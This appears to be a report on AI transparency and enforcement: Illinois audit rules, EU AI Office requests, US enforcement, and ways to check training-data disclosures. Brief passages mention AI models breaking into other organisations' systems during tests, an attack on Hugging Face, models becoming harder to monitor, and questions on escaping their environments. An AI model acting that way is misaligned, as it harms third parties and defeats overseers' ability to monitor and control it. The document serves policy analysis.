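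The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the text that became law, sets out the terms in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations:

| Step | Requirement in the engrossed bill |
|---|---|
| Scope and criteria | Compliance with the section on risk frameworks and transparency reports |
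| Independence | No financial interest between the two parties; no payment that depends on the result |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents |
| Security | The developer may restrict copying and notes, and require work on its premises |
| Report | Material deviations, internal controls, methods, information reviewed and conflicts of interest |
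| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it |

LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill that both chambers passed, confirms that it kept the requirements for audits, access, reporting and publication.

These terms resolve several problems that METR faced. The auditor has a legal right to the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report even if it dislikes the findings. But the audit measures compliance, and each developer writes its own risk framework. If Tern's developer were large enough to qualify and promised only to "review account security periodically", it could keep that promise and pass while leaving an old administrator account open. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which may expose such a weakness, but the bill sets no minimum security standard.

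The audit also leaves out some of the Act's duties. The engrossed bill puts the 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents in a different section, so an auditor would not have to check whether the developer met it. The state might also see less than the auditor. The developer must send the attorney general and the state's emergency agency a redacted copy of the report, and the version they can request may still have redactions.

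The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. The public may not see the first reports until 2029, because the bill requires annual audits but sets no deadline for completing the first. The Illinois audits might never begin if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act and keeps the July version's ban on state auditing rules.

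## Checking disclosures and enforcing the duties

The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, and no auditor will ever check most training data summaries. Someone who doubts a summary can query the model, plant marked text for the developer to collect, ask for a mathematical proof of the training, or search the training data. The last two need the developer's cooperation.

### Membership tests

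A language model estimates how likely each token is to come next. It usually assigns higher probabilities to text from its training data than to new text, so a membership test adds up these probabilities and flags any document that scores above a threshold. Clichés also score highly, whether or not the model trained on the document. Better tests compare the model with a second one that did not train on the document, or count only the least predictable words.

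These tests work poorly on large language models. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tried five of them on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters and public training data. Most did barely better than guessing. One reason is that a model usually processes each document only once or a few times among billions of others, so each one has very little effect on the model.

In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues applied a much stronger test to models of up to 1 billion parameters, training many comparison models with and without particular documents. Given one document from the training data and one from outside it, the test identified the training document less than 70% of the time in realistic conditions, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could not afford to train comparison copies of a leading model, and often cannot get a closed model's token probabilities either.

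Some earlier results looked better than they were because researchers had used articles written after a model's training as their examples of unused text. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that a simple classifier could outperform the tests without using the model, by recognising newer dates and topics.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a test flags 20% of the documents in the training data and 1% of the documents outside it, which would be a good result for a large model. If p is the probability, before the test, that a document is in the data, then the probability after a positive result is:

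0.20 × p / (0.20 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p))

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 45% |
| 10% | 69% | 8% |
| 1% | 17% | 0.8% |

The writer with short stories on her own website might start with about a 50% chance that they are in the training data if her logs show a visit from the developer's crawler. An authors' association that tests 100,000 books, of which 1,000 are in the data, starts with a 1% chance for each book. The test would flag 200 of those 1,000 books and 990 of the other 99,000, so only 17% of the flagged books (200 of 1,190) would be in the data. A negative result should barely change the writer's estimate, because the test misses four out of five documents that the developer used.

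She could get stronger evidence by testing 50 stories together. The chance of four or more flags is about 0.16% if the developer used none of the stories and over 99% if it used them all. If she started with a 1% probability that the developer used them, four or more flags would raise it to about 86%.

That calculation assumes the test's mistakes are independent. If she writes in a common style, the model may assign high probabilities to all her stories without having trained on any. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed comparing an author's published texts with similar unpublished ones. On Pythia's training data, their method distinguished collections used in training from unused ones, with no false positives. The writer would need many unpublished stories to try it.

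Long word-for-word output is better evidence, but it is available for few works. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some famous books, including the first Harry Potter novel, almost entirely. The largest models they tested had not memorised most books, even in part.

### Planted markers

A marker is a phrase that a website owner hides in a page to test later whether a model trained on that page. The owner could generate 1,000 random phrases, pick one at random to hide in her pages and keep the other 999 private. After the model's release, she would compare the probabilities the model assigns to all 1,000. If the model never trained on her pages, the hidden phrase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the highest probability.

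She therefore knows the false alarm rate exactly, whereas a membership test can only estimate it. Suppose the hidden phrase would come first only 20% of the time if the developer had used her pages. A positive result would still raise the probability that they were used from 1% to 67%, compared with 17% for the membership test above.

Shen and colleagues describe evidence from markers as "indisputable", which is slightly too strong. If another site had copied a website owner's pages, including the phrase hidden in them as a marker, the result would show that her text reached the model but not that the company crawled her site.

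Large models seldom learn a phrase that appears only a few times. In 2024 Johnny Wei and colleagues looked for random strings that happened to be in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and could reliably detect those that appeared at least 90 times. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues planted phrases in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They could not detect medium-length phrases repeated 100 times. When they repeated longer phrases 1,000 times, their test could tell a planted phrase from an unused one about 75% of the time.

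A writer with only 50 stories could not hide the same marker phrase in 1,000 texts, as a newspaper could. Ordinary filters that delete repeated or meaningless text may remove a marker, even if the developer is not looking for one. Markers also do not help with text that the developer collected before anyone planted them.

### Proofs of training

A cryptographic proof could show that a model learned only from a fixed set of files. The developer would first publish a commitment, a hash of the whole dataset that fixes its contents without revealing them. The developer would then prove that every training step used only that data. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the reader can check it without seeing the data or the weights.

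Producing such proofs is far too slow for a large model. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced them for an image model with 10 million parameters. Anyone could check a proof in 130 milliseconds, but producing one took about 15 minutes for each training step, and each step covered only 16 images. If the 8-billion-parameter model behind the hiring tool trained on 15 trillion tokens, with 4 million in each step, its training took 3.75 million steps. At 15 minutes each, producing the proofs one after another would take 107 years, even if a model 800 times larger needed no extra time per step.

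Methods that need less computation require more trust. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues suggested that a developer regularly save copies of the weights and record the order of the data, so that a checker could rerun a few stretches of training. Two years later, a team that included Jia reported that such records could be forged. Secure hardware can certify which code and files it processed, and it runs much closer to normal speed, but the checker has to trust the chip and its maker.

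Part of the idea is practical now. Tern's developer could arrange the hashes of its 10 billion documents in a tree and publish only the hash at the top. To prove later that a particular document was in the tree, it would need to reveal just 34 hashes, about 1 kilobyte. This would confirm a "yes" to the writer's question but not a "no", because a copy of her story with one comma missing has a completely different hash.

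### Searching the data

A person with the files and good software can answer most questions about them, but how they search matters. Shen and colleagues warn that a non-technical inspector may search only for exact phrases when the concern also covers paraphrases, translations and copies with typing errors.

If someone changed one word in ten of the writer's story at random, a 13-word passage would have a 25% chance of surviving intact (0.9 to the power of 13). An inspector who searched for every 13-word passage in the story would therefore find hundreds of matches, but a search for the hash of the whole story would find none. Neither search would find a Polish translation. That takes software that compares meanings, and someone to review its false matches.

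| Method | What the checker needs | Results on large models | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership test | Token probabilities; similar unused documents | Mostly close to guessing | Weak evidence about one document, stronger evidence about a collection |
| Planted marker | Many marked copies published before the data collection; token probabilities | Can work with about 90 to 1,000 copies | That the marked text reached the model |
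| Cryptographic proof | The developer's cooperation throughout training | Far too slow | That the model learned only from a fixed set of files |
| Inspection | The files, search software and a way to confirm that nothing is missing | Works at any size | Whether a text is in the files |

### Why omissions are harder to find

A summary can list a source that the developer did not use, or leave out one that it did. The first error is easier to check because the checker knows from the summary what to test. If Tern's developer falsely claimed to have trained on a collection of research papers, a checker could run a test on thousands of them at once. If the developer left out a pirated library, the checker would have to suspect that library and obtain a copy.

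Inspection has the same weakness, because the developer can leave the library off the computer it provides. An inspector can compare the files with records that are harder for the developer to change, such as the data centre's logs. Training the hiring tool's underlying model on 15 trillion tokens should take about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. If the logs show 7.9 × 10^23, the extra computation would cover about 1.5 trillion more tokens. Repeated data or a restarted run could explain the difference, but the inspector could ask the developer about it. This method works only for large omissions. A library of 800,000 books would add 100 billion tokens, or 0.7%, which is too little to notice.

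People who worked with the data are often a better source. Shen and colleagues expect that regulators may depend on complaints from data workers, vendors and rights holders. Court cases can also force a company to hand over its records. In June 2025, a judge in a case brought by authors found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. The evidence came from the company's records and staff, not from tests of its models. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

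Checkers can also look for the data sources named in lawsuits. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab reported that no public summary mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. Some of these omissions may be correct, since the accusations may be wrong, but a regulator could ask about each source by name.

### The AI Office's first requests

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could engage with providers of general-purpose models only informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office can now compel them to answer, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

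The Commission sent one set of questions to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to Constantin, Virkkunen added in October that the questions cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

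A second set of requests, about copyright, went to companies that had not published a training data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received these, but The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives more than 30 as the total for all the requests, so the number that received copyright questions is uncertain. The Commission did not name the recipients.

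OpenAI and Anthropic later received further requests about the summer incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the new questions: how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

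As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, though lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies there.

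These would be difficult first cases. A case over the missing domain lists would be simpler, but the Commission has not announced formal proceedings about them.

### Powers and fines

If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then impose a fine. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) warns that giving inaccurate information, or failing to give the AI Office access to a model, may itself trigger enforcement. The Commission can also evaluate models, order a company to take particular measures and restrict a model's access to the EU market. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission may interview a company's staff during an investigation.

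The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover, while one with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) describes the AI Office's routine check of a summary as assessing whether it conforms to the template. According to Scannell and colleagues, the Office will not check whether a provider used a particular work, and rights holders still have to prove this in court. A complete but false summary could pass this check.

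A direct question is much more powerful. Tern's developer might argue that a vague phrase such as "scanned books" covers a pirated library. If the Office asks whether the company trained on that library, the company has to admit it, refuse to answer or lie, and it can be fined for refusing or lying. But the Office needs a lead to ask the right question.

The Office has opened a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, which Fortune reports is adding 38 staff to monitor companies. That is a small team to cover the security, copyright practices and summaries of more than 100 models.

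In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote an open letter asking EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about computation and test results. They argued in the letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. An independent measure of computation would also help inspectors find large omissions from the training data.

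### Enforcement in the United States

California's AB 2013 requires a training data summary but names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A court would have to decide what counts as one violation. If it counted each missing summary once, the penalty for each would be at most $2,500, and the EU's €15 million would be about 6,000 times as large, ignoring the exchange rate. If it counted each affected Californian, the total could be very large.

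Private parties can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only if they lost money or property because of the missing disclosure. An author would have to show that the lack of disclosure caused her a loss, which is harder than showing that someone copied her book. Even if she won, she could get only a court order or the return of money, not a penalty.

A company with something to hide may therefore be better off breaking the disclosure law. US copyright law generally allows damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, if the owner registered it in time. Suppose Tern's developer unlawfully copied 10,000 registered books. Admitting this could expose the company to at least $7.5 million in damages, while leaving the books out of the summary could cost it $2,500, as long as nobody finds out about the copying some other way.

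The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without an AI disclosure law because it has the power to stop deceptive business practices. If a company promises that its chatbot stops when the filter fails, but the chatbot carries on, the promise may be deceptive. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. With those documents, the agency can compare what the companies told the public with what their staff knew. The FTC has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

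In 2021 the FTC accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping photos it had promised to delete. Everalbum settled and had to delete the photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. Losing a model could hurt a developer far more than a fine, but the FTC had to discover the broken promise before it could act.

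California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 against OpenAI alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case has less to do with disclosure, but OpenAI's August report described warning signs from before the attack, which a plaintiff could use to argue that the company should have foreseen it. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less after an incident unless a law requires more.

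### The specification gap

Even honest and complete disclosures may achieve little. Shen and colleagues describe three gaps between transparency laws and their goals, and compare AI summaries with the nutrition labels on American food. They published the analysis in January 2026, so it can be tested against events since then.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and the information it requires. AB 2013, for example, originally required "a description" of the data, but after industry groups objected, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges for the amount of data. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill because it wanted workers to know what data was used to train systems that might evaluate them, but a summary that mentions "publicly available data" doesn't give them that information.

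The broad size bands in the EU template, which Open Future criticised, and the missing domain lists leave a similar gap.

A case at the EU's Court of Justice shows the effect on litigants. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles, and the Hungarian court asked whether training on such articles was legal. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), which advises the Court but does not bind it, treats the questions about training as hypothetical, partly because "nothing supports the assumption" that Google had trained its models on the articles. Szpunar accepted that the chatbot had presumably used them to answer questions, which anyone can observe from outside.

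The Commission has promised to explore further ways for rights holders to get the information they need. For now, the specification gap is about as wide as Shen and colleagues described.

### The enforcement gap

American food labels have been compulsory for decades, but the authorities seldom check whether they are true. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture both later stopped checking labels this way. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

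Consumers have no right to sue under federal law, so enforcement falls mostly to competitors. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed the juice maker POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained very little of either juice, but a jury later sided with Coca-Cola. Shen and colleagues think AI disclosures will be even harder to check, because nobody can identify a dataset's sources from a finished model the way a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a carton of juice.

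Events in the EU suggest that enforcement makes a difference. The leading developers published no training data summaries for months after the duty began, then released several around when the AI Office's powers took effect. This timing makes the threat of fines a more likely explanation than developers needing time to prepare.

More companies therefore now publish a summary, but the summaries are not much more complete, and outsiders cannot tell whether they are true. Checking a random sample, as the FDA did in 1994, would be a good next step. The AI Office could choose ten summaries a year and ask each provider for the internal records behind five of its answers.

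### The impact gap

An impact gap exists when accurate information does not lead to better conduct. Disclosure changes conduct only if readers understand the information, can choose another product, and put enough pressure on companies to change. American home buyers can receive 50 disclosure forms, which confuse them and do not prevent predatory loans. Users of AI models may have no alternative to choose, since almost every developer trains on as much of the web as it can.

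Disclosure rules can also encourage companies to report too much. After the US required food companies to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies faced less risk from over-reporting than from under-reporting. Google's summary under AB 2013 is similarly broad. It covers products from Search to YouTube and says that datasets "may include" copyrighted material, which protects Google from the accusation that it hid something but gives an author no useful information.

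Other evidence from food labels is more encouraging. In a 2019 review, Siyi Shangguan and colleagues found that labelling led manufacturers to cut artificial trans fat by about 64%, although that figure comes from only three studies. Sodium fell by only about 9%. The trans fat labels gave a number for a specific ingredient that shoppers had learned to avoid and that manufacturers could replace. A public summary that gives a size band and a list of categories is unlikely to have a similar effect.

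There is little evidence so far that training data summaries have changed how companies collect data, though the first summaries show that they have changed what companies write, sometimes for the worse. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model named Books3, a collection that turned out to contain pirated books, as a data source. Authors cited the paper when they sued Meta in July. Meta released Llama 2 the same month with a paper that described its data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta had probably chosen that wording before the lawsuit, but other developers could see that naming Books3 had given the plaintiffs evidence to use against the company.

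### Readers who can use a disclosure

The best reply to the impact gap is that the most important readers of disclosures are professionals, not consumers. Hardly any consumers will study a list of 200,000 domains, but a journalist can search it, a researcher can compare it with other companies' lists, and a lawyer can attach it to a claim.

Outsiders have already examined companies' disclosures several times. After Meta named Books3, the journalist Alex Reisner identified the books in it, and The Atlantic published a search tool so that authors could look for their own. In June 2026 a few expert readers noticed one passage in Anthropic's system card for Fable, and within days the company reversed its policy of secretly weakening some answers. The AI Accountability Lab has published a list of missing summaries and shared its findings with the AI Office. Some of the Office's first requests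 went to companies that had not published a summary, though the Office could easily have identified those companies itself.

These readers need summaries that are easy to find and compare, and many are not. Universities, newspapers and nonprofits may also lack the money and time to check every new model. A regulator could help cheaply by collecting all the summaries on one website in a format that software can read.

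Litigants need more specific information than journalists do, but even a partial disclosure can help them. Suppose a writer doesn't know whether Tern's developer visited her website, and starts with a probability of 1% that her stories are in the data. A positive membership test would raise this to 17%, which would not persuade a court. If the developer's list named her domain, she might reasonably start at 50%, and the same test result would raise the probability to 95%.
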